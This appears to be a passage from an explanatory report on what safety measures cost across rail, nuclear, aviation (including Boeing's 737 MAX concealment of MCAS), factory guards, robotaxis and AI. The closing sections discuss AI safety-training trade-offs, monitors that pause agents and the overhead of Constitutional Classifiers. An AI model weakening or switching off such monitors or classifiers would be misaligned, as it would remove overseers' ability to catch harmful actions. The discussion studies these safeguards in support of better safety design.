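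They were right that the official average was too low if it left out the worst accidents. But their result is weaker evidence about the whole network, because they chose a busy route that had just had two serious crashes and argued for a value of life well above the one Railtrack had proposed. It supports ATP on the busiest lines, as the opposition had suggested, more strongly than ATP everywhere.

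TPWS could also be installed sooner. The public inquiry called for full protection on the fastest routes by 2008, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. If ATP had covered the whole network by then and prevented every accident of this kind, it would still have taken until about 2017 to prevent as many accidents in total as TPWS, which would have started five years earlier and prevented 65% of them.

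Once TPWS was in place, a better system had fewer accidents left to prevent. A 2002 industry report put the cost of moving quickly to a more advanced system at £75 million per life saved. It also argued that a rushed schedule would lead to more deaths by pushing passengers onto the roads, which are more dangerous. Evans and a colleague later studied this effect for a similar safety measure and found that it would be small, so the high cost per life was a much better reason to wait.

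### The United States required the expensive system

The American version of ATP is Positive Train Control, or PTC. Regulators had considered it for years and rejected it as poor value. After a 2005 accident that killed nine people and a 2008 collision in California that killed 25, Congress required railroads to install it by the end of 2015.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then had to write a rule that failed its own cost-benefit test. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives the FRA's estimates for 20 years as $13.2 billion in costs and $674 million in benefits. Evans's comparison puts the American decision beside the British ones:

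| | ATP in Britain | TPWS in Britain | PTC in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Safety benefits | £57 million | £99 million | $674 million |
| Cost as a multiple of benefits | 8.5 | 5.6 | 19.6 |
| Value of preventing a death | £0.784 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 8% | None | 3% |
| Decision | Rejected | Required | Required |

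The multiples are only roughly comparable because the discount rates differ, but PTC would have failed even the most demanding British test, which uses a factor of 10. Net of the damage it would avoid, PTC cost about $165 million for each death, or equivalent in injuries, prevented. The FRA concluded that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC". Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, complained that the congressional hearings and committee reports contained no analysis of alternatives.

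Private freight railroads paid most of the cost of positive train control, and public money paid for much of the work on commuter lines. The railroads had forecast a cost of $10 to $14 billion over 20 years for freight alone, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OIRA Releases Positive Train Control Rule* (2011). By 2018 they had spent more than $10 billion and were still installing it, so the forecast was about the right size but probably too low. GAO reported that the FRA reduced some requirements in 2012 and expected the change to save $620 to $818 million over 20 years.

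The schedule was less accurate. Congress extended the deadline, and PTC was not working on every required line until December 2020. Meanwhile, speeding trains derailed in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and in Washington State in 2017, killing three. Federal investigators found that PTC would have prevented both accidents. A cheaper system that railroads could have installed sooner might also have prevented them.

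The money could also have been spent on preventing more common accidents. In the 2000s, about 89% of the people killed on US railways, excluding trespassers, died at level crossings, while only about 3% died in the collisions and derailments that PTC is meant to reduce. Progressive Railroading (2010) reported the railroads' warning that paying for PTC could leave less money for other safety technology. The railroads had an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures make their concern reasonable.

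Supporters hoped PTC would pay for itself by letting railroads run trains closer together or save fuel. Those savings would have made the overhead much smaller, but Evans found them hard to identify and measure.

### How much of nuclear power's cost comes from safety rules?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require any change that is necessary for adequate protection of the public, whatever it costs. The NRC can generally require other changes to an existing plant only if they substantially improve safety and justify their cost.

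The NRC bases its dollar value for radiation exposure on the value of preventing a death. In 2022 it used $9 million per death and assumed that each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, carries a 0.058% chance of causing serious harm such as a fatal cancer. Multiplying the two gives about $5,200 per person-rem, so a measure that prevents 100 person-rem is worth about $520,000.

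Researchers disagree about how much these and earlier rules have raised construction costs. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that repeated tightening of the rules had quadrupled the cost of a US plant after adjusting for inflation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase.

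The two accounts may overlap. Some of the extra supervision probably existed to satisfy regulators, and a rule that changes during construction can leave workers idle while engineers redesign the plant. Poor management can also leave workers idle. This makes it hard to put a single percentage on the cost of safety, especially since nobody has built a commercial fleet of unregulated reactors for comparison.

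The most recent large US nuclear project doesn't show how much safety rules add to costs either. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were supposed to cost about $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion, and they started about seven years late. Electricity customers paid much of the difference. The builders had to meet strict rules, but they also began before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

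In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by November 2026. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest radiation dose carries some risk, along with the related principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The Department of Energy, which can authorise some test reactors itself, dropped that principle from its own rules in January 2026.

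Supporters of these reforms expect cheaper reactors to save lives by replacing coal plants, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity. That could be true even if each new reactor were slightly less safe. But it depends on safety rules being a large part of the cost, which researchers dispute. If poor management causes most of the overruns, weaker rules would reduce protection without getting many more reactors built. It will be years before construction records can show which explanation is right.

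### Lighter rules for light aircraft

The FAA limits how often a failure may occur according to its consequences. The limit for catastrophic failures in airliners came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a target of one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and divided the target equally among them, which limited each to one such failure per billion hours.

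This rule doesn't require anyone to put a price on a death, but it relies on the manufacturer to judge the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing misjudged the severity of failures in the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

In small aircraft, the same limit may have kept useful equipment out of the cockpit. Most fatal accidents in light aircraft result from pilots' mistakes, such as losing control or flying into terrain in poor visibility. Electronic displays and warning devices can help pilots avoid these mistakes, but few owners will pay for equipment developed to airliner standards. The FAA repeated the airliner calculation for small single-engine aircraft, starting from about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility and assuming only 10 critical systems. The result was a much more lenient limit:

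| Effect of a failure | Most frequent allowed on an airliner | Most frequent allowed on the smallest aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million hours |

The FAA also reduced the required software level for catastrophic failures from A to C. This saves little by Hilderman's figures, but by the Rockwell Collins productivity figures, a line of level A code takes three to four times as long to produce as a line of level C code.

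The FAA went further for some optional equipment. In 2014 it simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators, which warn pilots that a wing is close to losing lift. In 2016 it extended a similar approach to other optional safety equipment whose failure would have only minor effects. That year it also began to approve electronic attitude displays designed for home-built aircraft as replacements in certified light aircraft. Garmin sold one for a little over $2,000.

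Aircraft owners paid for the equipment and could choose not to buy it. The FAA accepted less confidence that each device would work so that more aircraft would have one. In an example with invented figures, a fully certified device costs $10,000 and prevents 30% of a certain kind of accident in aircraft that have it, and 10% of owners buy it. A cheaper version costs $2,000 and prevents 27%, and half of owners buy it. Across the whole fleet, the certified device prevents 3% of these accidents and the cheaper one prevents 13.5%.

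There is some evidence that the devices themselves help. In a government project in Alaska, the FAA paid to equip small commercial aircraft with satellite navigation and terrain displays, and the accident rate of equipped aircraft reportedly fell by 47% between 2000 and 2004. That supports wider use of the equipment, but it doesn't show whether cheaper approval increases use or how much it reduces reliability. National accident rates can't show this either, because pil
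ot training and the use of tablet computers for navigation changed over the same period.

The argument for less assurance is strongest when the alternative is no device and a failure leaves the user no worse off than before. An angle-of-attack indicator meets both conditions if it fails by going blank, but it may not if it gives a falsely reassuring reading, because a pilot who trusts it could fly closer to a stall than a pilot without one. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) also met both conditions, but train companies gained little from buying it, so it was widely adopted only after the law required it.

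An AI monitor that can only pause an agent is similar to an optional cockpit warning, as long as its owner doesn't give the agent more freedom because of it. A law requiring full certification for every such monitor could leave more agents with no monitor at all. But if a company relies on the monitor to let an agent make large payments without human approval, a missed warning can cause a loss that would not otherwise have happened, and the case for stricter assurance is much stronger.

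## How cost shaped the safety choices of manufacturers and operators

Regulators set minimum standards, but manufacturers usually assess their own hazards, and operators decide each day whether to use the safeguards. Cost or lost time can influence all of these decisions. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for the 737 MAX, and this affected the aircraft's design and what the company told the FAA. In German factories, workers often bypass guards that their employers have paid for, because the guards slow them down. Robotaxi companies are still deciding how much backup equipment and human help to pay for.

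### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high.

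Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down until the pilots disabled it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

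Boeing's hazard rating made the one-sensor design of MCAS acceptable. The company rated unintended activation as "major", and the FAA lets major failures on an airliner occur 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. FAA guidance also says that no single component's failure should cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design. Engineers can legitimately save money by splitting a strict requirement between independent parts, but Boeing's low rating left no strict requirement to split.

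The rating also reduced the amount of analysis. According to Indonesia's accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, a major rating did not oblige Boeing to trace every possible fault forward to its effects, or to trace an accident back to its possible causes. Either analysis would probably have drawn attention to the single sensor.

Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the tail as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor failure that might set it off. A real sensor failure also triggered airspeed and altitude alerts and made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall. On the two accident flights and an earlier Lion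 Air flight with the same fault, the crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing had some evidence that the rating was wrong. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another engineer raised the issue of faulty readings in June 2016, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing later told the House Committee that its experts had considered repeated activation and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques.

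Meanwhile, MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing originally designed it for sharp turns at high speed, but in March 2016 extended it to low speeds, including those around takeoff and landing. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the rating stayed at "major".

It is less clear that Boeing used one sensor to save money. The aircraft already had a second sensor, though comparing the two would have needed extra software and testing. The version of MCAS on Boeing's tanker for the US Air Force used two sensors. The FAA (2022) found that the MAX handled like the previous model even with MCAS failed, so MCAS could have safely switched itself off whenever the sensors disagreed. The most likely explanation is that the hazard rating allowed the simpler design, so nobody had to justify it.

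An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped the Lion Air crews. The MAX was supposed to provide one, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing continued to deliver aircraft while some of its employees knew about the defect. Boeing and the FAA do not consider the alert critical to safety. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor. A repair company had supplied the faulty sensor, which already had an error of 21 degrees.

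### Avoiding simulator training

The evidence that cost influenced decisions is much stronger for pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to fly the MAX after only a short computer course. The FAA approved a course that it estimated would take about two hours. Simulator training would have required pilots to travel to a full-flight simulator and miss paid flights. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX called avoiding simulator training a "design objective".

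In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. CBS News put the possible cost of this contract at $400 million, which fits Southwest's plan to operate nearly 400 MAX aircraft by 2026. The payment would be roughly 1% of the price of each aircraft, judging by Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 aircraft, mostly MAX, which was worth $22 billion, or about $96 million each.

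Airlines may have worried more about delay than about the price of the training. In January 2020 only 34 MAX simulators existed worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. Training them all on it at 20 pilots a day would have taken seven months.

Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training for pilots restricted the design of the 737 MAX. The House Committee found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates speed from other measurements and can reveal a faulty sensor, partly because it would have added cost and might have led the FAA to require simulator training. In 2014 an employee warned that some proposed new alerts could also lead the FAA to require it.

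Cost also affected what Boeing disclosed. One FAA group decides whether an aircraft is airworthy, and another decides how much training its pilots need. Boeing admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that it told the airworthiness group it had extended MCAS to low speeds but did not tell the training group.

The training group provisionally approved the computer course in August 2016. Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two then concealed the change, and the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report. As a result, pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud charges in 2022, but Boeing again accepted this account of events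 in 2025.

Simulator training in 2017 might not have covered this failure, so we can't be sure it would have prevented the crashes. But the training group would have had a reason to ask about MCAS, and pilots might have known it existed.

### What Boeing saved and what it lost

Boeing admitted that it had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training through the deception. Its agreements with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2021 and 2025 cost it much more:

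| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | $487.2 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $944.5 million |
| **Total** | **$3,201.7 million** |
| Further required spending on compliance, quality and safety | At least $455 million |

The penalties and compensation were 13 times the saving. The full loss was much larger, because it also included private lawsuits, lost orders and the cost of a 20-month US grounding.

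The comparison relies on hindsight, since Boeing did not know that two aircraft would crash. If the company had stood to lose only the $3.2 billion, the saving would not have been worth the risk once the chance of that loss exceeded about 8%. For a $20 billion loss, the threshold would have been about 1%. Even a purely self-interested company therefore had good reason to check its assumptions about pilots more carefully.

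Inside Boeing, the cost of simulator training was easier to see than the risk of a crash. The cost appeared in a contract, and particular employees expected to be blamed for it. In 2014 the chief technical pilot joked about being remembered as the person who "cost Boeing tens of millions of dollars". Nobody had a comparable figure for the risk of a crash, and the "major" rating made that risk look smaller.

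Boeing's customers eventually had to pay for the training anyway. The FAA now requires simulator sessions that include an MCAS activation and a runaway tail control. Airlines must also test the MCAS signal every 6,000 flight hours, and both flight control computers, rather than just one, must work before an aircraft can carry passengers. The redesigned MCAS is weaker and uses both sensors, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*.

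### Machine guards that workers defeat

A company can also lose the benefit of a good safeguard after buying it. Many machine tools have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers can defeat it by bridging the switch or removing the guard.

Nobody had reliable figures for how often this happened in Germany until Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated it for the country's accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. About 1,000 safety experts estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. DGUV has also described the result as more than a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines, which is a different measure. If a worker defeats one of a machine's five guards,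 the whole machine counts towards the first figure, but only 20% of its guards count towards the second.

The experts thought people defeated guards mainly to make work easier or faster. This often happened during setup and troubleshooting, when a worker needs to see what the machine is doing and a closed guard blocks the view. Some maintenance tasks were impossible with the guard working. These explanations come from safety experts, and workers might have emphasized production targets more.

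A small delay adds up when it recurs all day. In an invented example, a guard adds 20 seconds each time a worker reaches into the machine, which happens 60 times in an eight-hour shift. The delays total 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. Over 220 shifts a year, with labour at €40 an hour, the lost time costs about €2,900. The worker notices the delay on every reach, unlike the price of the interlock, which the owner sees once on an invoice.

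A higher integrity level does little to protect workers who defeat an interlock. Suppose an interlock fails on 1 demand in 100, and workers have defeated it on 1 demand in 10. It will fail to protect them on about 10.9% of demands. Making the interlock ten times more dependable would reduce this only to 10.1%, even though the owner might have paid for an extra SIL. Halving how often workers defeat it would reduce the figure to about 6%.

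A follow-up survey of 840 workplace safety specialists ended in 2022. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reported the specialists' estimate that people still tampered with more than a quarter of all machines, causing about 10,000 injuries a year. Managers mostly tolerated the tampering, and EUROGIP reported that the survey found a statistical link between accidents and managers' tolerance of frequent tampering. The decline from 37% may not be real, because both figures are expert estimates and the surveys may have covered different kinds of machines.

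The rules changed between the two surveys. Manufacturers and operators in Germany now have to prevent incentives to defeat safeguards as well as the tampering itself. DGUV offers a matrix for assessing these incentives, and ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, takes a similar approach. For each task and operating mode, the designer asks whether the work would be easier, faster or more visible without the guard. If it would, the designer should first try to change the machine. For example, a setup mode could let the machine run slowly with the guard open while the worker holds down a switch. If the designer can't remove the incentive, they should make tampering harder with measures such as tamper-resistant screws and hidden switches.

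This way, the manufacturer pays once to reduce a delay that workers would otherwise face every day. In the invented example, a setup mode that eliminated most of the delay could save the owner more than €2,000 a year and might soon pay for itself. But a buyer who compared only purchase prices would see a more expensive machine. Before adding a safeguard, developers of AI agents could likewise compare the one-time cost of a better design with the delay it would save, since users who switch off approval prompts are also avoiding a repeated delay.

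### Backup equipment in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have made different choices about redundancy. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and have backup computing, steering and braking. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Different kinds of sensors should be less likely to fail together than several cameras, since glare that blinds a camera does not necessarily affect radar. But they cost more and require more software to combine their readings.

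The more miles a car drives, the less this equipment adds to the cost of each mile. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over 4 million miles a week. That is about 69,000 miles a year per vehicle. Suppose additional sensors and backup systems cost $20,000 per car, an invented figure, and last five years. They would add about 6 cents a mile to the cost of running a Waymo vehicle, compared with 33 cents a mile for a private car that travels 12,000 miles a year.

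A robotaxi company can therefore afford much more redundancy than a private owner. This may help explain why Tesla, which developed its driving system for cars it sells to the public, chose cheaper sensors. It also means that comparing equipment prices alone exaggerates the disadvantage of a heavily used vehicle with more backups.

### People who help from a distance

Robotaxis still need human help in situations they can't handle. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars on the road, though they have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress (2026). TechYes (2026) reported that most of Tesla's robotaxis still had a safety driver in the front passenger seat.

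The table applies these three arrangements to Waymo's 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week, at an assumed staff cost of $20 an hour. The last two rows are upper limits because they count every car as on the road day and night.

| Arrangement | People on duty | Staff cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| One person per 43 cars (Waymo) | 70 | $0.59 |
| One person per 3 cars (China's earlier rule) | Up to 1,000 | Up to $8.40 |
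| One person per car (safety driver) | Up to 3,000 | Up to $25.20 |

A company that can safely move from the bottom row to the top removes almost all of this overhead, so it has a strong incentive to reduce supervision as early as it can, but it is hard to know when that is safe. The ratio does not measure autonomy, because the people do different jobs. A safety driver watches the road continuously, while Waymo's agents mostly respond to queries from the car.

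Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told Congress its remote staff had never driven its cars on US roads. Some could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour, but they had done so only in training. Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drove cars at up to 10 miles an hour, according to TechYes. Remote driving depends much more on a fast, reliable connection than remote advice does.

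US senator Ed Markey investigated seven self-driving vehicle companies and found that the signal delay between cars and remote staff varied, and that each company apparently set its own limit. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office pointed out that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a car follows bad advice, remote staff become another possible cause of accidents, and the company can't count them as an independent layer of protection.

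Waymo was also the only one of these companies to use overseas remote staff, based in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office called this risky for safety, security and privacy. Waymo replied that all its agents hold driver's licences and undergo background checks and drug tests. Waymo may do this partly to pay lower wages, though it might also want staff in different time zones. At the staffing level in the table, halving every agent's wage would save only about 30 cents a ride, but the annual saving would be $6 million, which is easy to notice in a budget.

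### Why the fleets' safety records are hard to compare

A lower crash rate would not by itself show that extra sensors or more remote staff were worth their cost. The companies drive in different cities, on different roads and in different weather. A safety driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so a fleet with safety drivers may look safer than its software is. Companies also change their vehicles, software and staffing together, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of each.

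Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles before we could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. At 4 million miles a week, that takes 14 months, and a fleet a hundredth of the size would need 120 years.

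Less serious crashes are more common and allow an earlier comparison, but companies and police record them inconsistently. These crashes may also provide little evidence about backup brakes or computers, which matter only when the main system fails, so a company could remove a backup and see no change in its crash rate for years.

### Size, visibility and who pays

| | Size of the overhead | Who notices it | Who pays | Who gets the protection |
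|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator training for the MAX | About 1% of the aircraft's price, by the Southwest contract | Sales staff, managers and airlines | Airlines, or Boeing under some contracts | Passengers and crews |
| Machine guards | About 4% of a shift in the invented example | Workers, many times a day | Workers in effort, employers in output | Workers |
| Remote help for robotaxis | About $0.59 a ride at the assumed wage | Managers, in every payroll | Robotaxi companies | Passengers and other road users |

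None of these overheads was large compared with the value of the product, and how visible an overhead is seems to matter more than its size. A contract penalty, a delay or a payroll is certain and immediate, while a prevented accident leaves no record. An AI safeguard that adds 1% to a company's costs could therefore still be at risk if the whole burden falls on one team's budget or on users, as longer waits.

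Who pays for a safeguard also matters, but it doesn't fully explain these choices. Boeing saved money at the expense of passengers' safety, which fits the usual view that people spend too little on protecting others. But factory workers give up their own protection to save a few seconds, and charging the beneficiary for a safeguard would not have solved that problem.

These cases can't show how often cost leads companies to weaken safeguards. We know so much about Boeing's decisions because two aircraft crashed and the House Committee then obtained about 600,000 pages of records. A similar search at a manufacturer with no crashes would probably also find records of employees worrying about cost. To measure the effect of cost pressure, researchers would need to compare companies that faced similar pressure, including those that kept their safeguards and those that dropped them without an accident.

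Boeing's tanker comes closest to such a comparison, since the same company used two sensors there. But the tanker's customer, the Air Force, had its own requirements, so the difference may have had nothing to do with cost. The German surveys are more useful for judging how common a problem is, because they covered machines whether or not anyone had been hurt. AI companies could collect better data than either by recording how often users switch off a safeguard and how long it had made them wait beforehand.

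## Measured capability and computing costs of AI safeguards

AI developers can make a model safer by changing its training or by adding a separate check. Changing the training can reduce the model's capability, which researchers measure by giving it the same tests before and after. A separate check doesn't change the model but uses extra computing on every request. Measured losses from safety training range from nothing to half of a model's reasoning accuracy. The overhead of one well-documented check fell from about 24% of the model's computing to about 1%.

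### What human feedback cost early models

To turn early language models into assistants, developers asked people to compare answers and trained the models to produce the kind people preferred. This training weakened some of the models' other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues reported "minimal regressions" on language tests in 2022, according to Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026). Lin and colleagues later measured the losses more systematically and found them in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The best remedy they tested was to merge models by averaging their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but a slight loss remained.

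The same training made the models much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model they had trained with feedback to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The tax was therefore small when measured by test scores but negative when measured by people's preferences.

### Safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, using two kinds of example. DirectRefusal examples had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples had long reasoning before the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH500) and an advanced science test (GPQA), and the percentage of harmful questions that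 got a harmful answer.

| Stage of training | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered the reasoning model's average accuracy by 7 percentage points, a relative drop of 11%. DirectRefusal lowered it by 31 points, or 49%, and left the model less accurate on all three tests than it had been before it learned to reason. DirectRefusal also removed nearly all the harmful answers, while SafeChain removed about half. The averages are somewhat rough because AIME, with 30 questions, counts as much as MATH500, with 500.

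The two training runs took 10 and 15 minutes on eight processors and cost about $4 and $6, assuming $3 per processor-hour. A developer who recorded only the computing bill would have considered the tax negligible, even though the model had lost half its accuracy.

A loss of capability doesn't guarantee a gain in safety. Huang and colleagues repeated the science test with two other reasoning models. One, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain training, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point but still gave harmful answers to 42% of the questions, down from 51%. They suspected that this loss was small because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what this one already wrote.

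They concluded that some trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. But their method was a severe test, because the safety examples included nothing to preserve the model's skill at mathematics or science. Researchers have since tried gentler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. DirectRefusal had the shortest reasoning and the largest loss of reasoning ability, so length can't be the only factor.

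*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. Each training step makes a small change to the weights. If a change that would improve safety would also make reasoning worse, the method removes only the part that harms reasoning. For example, if a safety step would move the model 3 units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and 1 unit in a direction that damages it, the method removes only the 1-unit movement.

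Sun and colleagues reported that this training method made models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning ability. They also refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with other methods. The mathematical guarantee is only approximate, because it ignores effects that matter when training steps are large. The method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so the abilities that conflict most may get the least protection.

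Part of the tax also shifts from lost capability to training costs. Another AI model has to grade sample answers for safe reasoning, harmlessness, consistency and usefulness, and the developer has to assemble reasoning problems as well as harmful questions. The extra cost is probably worthwhile for a widely used model, because the developer pays it only once.

### A mathematical definition

Young tried to define the alignment tax in terms of how a model represents information. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, which we can picture as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Alignment training moves the model's representations only a limited distance.

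With a single capability, the tax rate is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

- At 90 degrees the rate is 0. The developer can improve safety as much as the distance allows without changing the capability.
- At 60 degrees the rate is 25%. A developer who keeps the capability constant can get 87% of the largest possible safety gain.
- At 30 degrees the rate is 75%, and the same developer can get only 50%.

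The rate is better understood as a measure of how closely safety and capability are linked. It isn't the percentage of capability that a model loses, and it doesn't show whether the model loses any, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a rate of 25%, but a move towards safety improves capability at 60 degrees and damages it at 120. Young describes a rate of 100% as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss, but Young's formula also gives 100% when the two directions coincide, and safety and capability then rise together.

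The theory also predicts how the overlap between safety and a capability changes as models grow. Part of the overlap is inherent in the data. The rest arises because the model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If the directions are otherwise random, this second part is about the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it would be 10% in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 1% in a model with 10,000. But if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions, this part would not shrink.

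A developer could test this by plotting the tax on each task against model size. If the tax falls as models grow, larger models should solve the problem, but if it levels off, the conflict is probably inherent. Young pointed out that earlier experiments fit the theory but don't count as evidence for it, because they would fit many other theories too.

### Did safety training ever improve reasoning?

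The evidence for a negative tax on reasoning is weaker than the evidence that human feedback made models more useful. SafeChain reported that training on its dataset made models safer and raised their scores on some reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their tests, but they used only 1,000 of the SafeChain examples. Their study was therefore not an exact replication, and both results could be right.

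DeepSeek wrote that the last stage of R1's training aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. A higher score after such a stage doesn't show that the safety training helped, because the reasoning practice may have added more than the safety examples took away. To find out, a developer would have to train a second model with the same reasoning practice but no safety examples.

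Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, and count any improvement as a tax of zero. A researcher who averaged this measure over many models would therefore include the losses but not the gains, and would find a positive tax even if safety training had no effect on average.

### What a separate classifier costs

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed, and AI models use those rules to generate training examples for the classifiers. In the first system, one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer as Claude produced it.

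*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put the overhead of that system at 23.7% of the cost of running the model it protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives about 1% more computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give a further figure of 3.5%, which is easy to confuse with the 1%. These percentages have different baselines:

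| Figure | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 23.7% more computing (first system) | Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers |
| 0.38 points more refusals (first system) | Refusal rate without classifiers, in 5,000 conversations |
| About 1% more computing (next system) | Running Claude Opus 4.0 without classifiers |
| 3.5% of the computing (next system) | The previous classifier system |
| 0.05% refused (next system) | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one month |

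The two computing figures for the next system are reasonably consistent. If the old classifiers used 23.7% as much computing as the model and the new ones use 3.5% of that, the new overhead is about 0.8%. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its model, the classifiers would cost about $1 million instead of $24 million.

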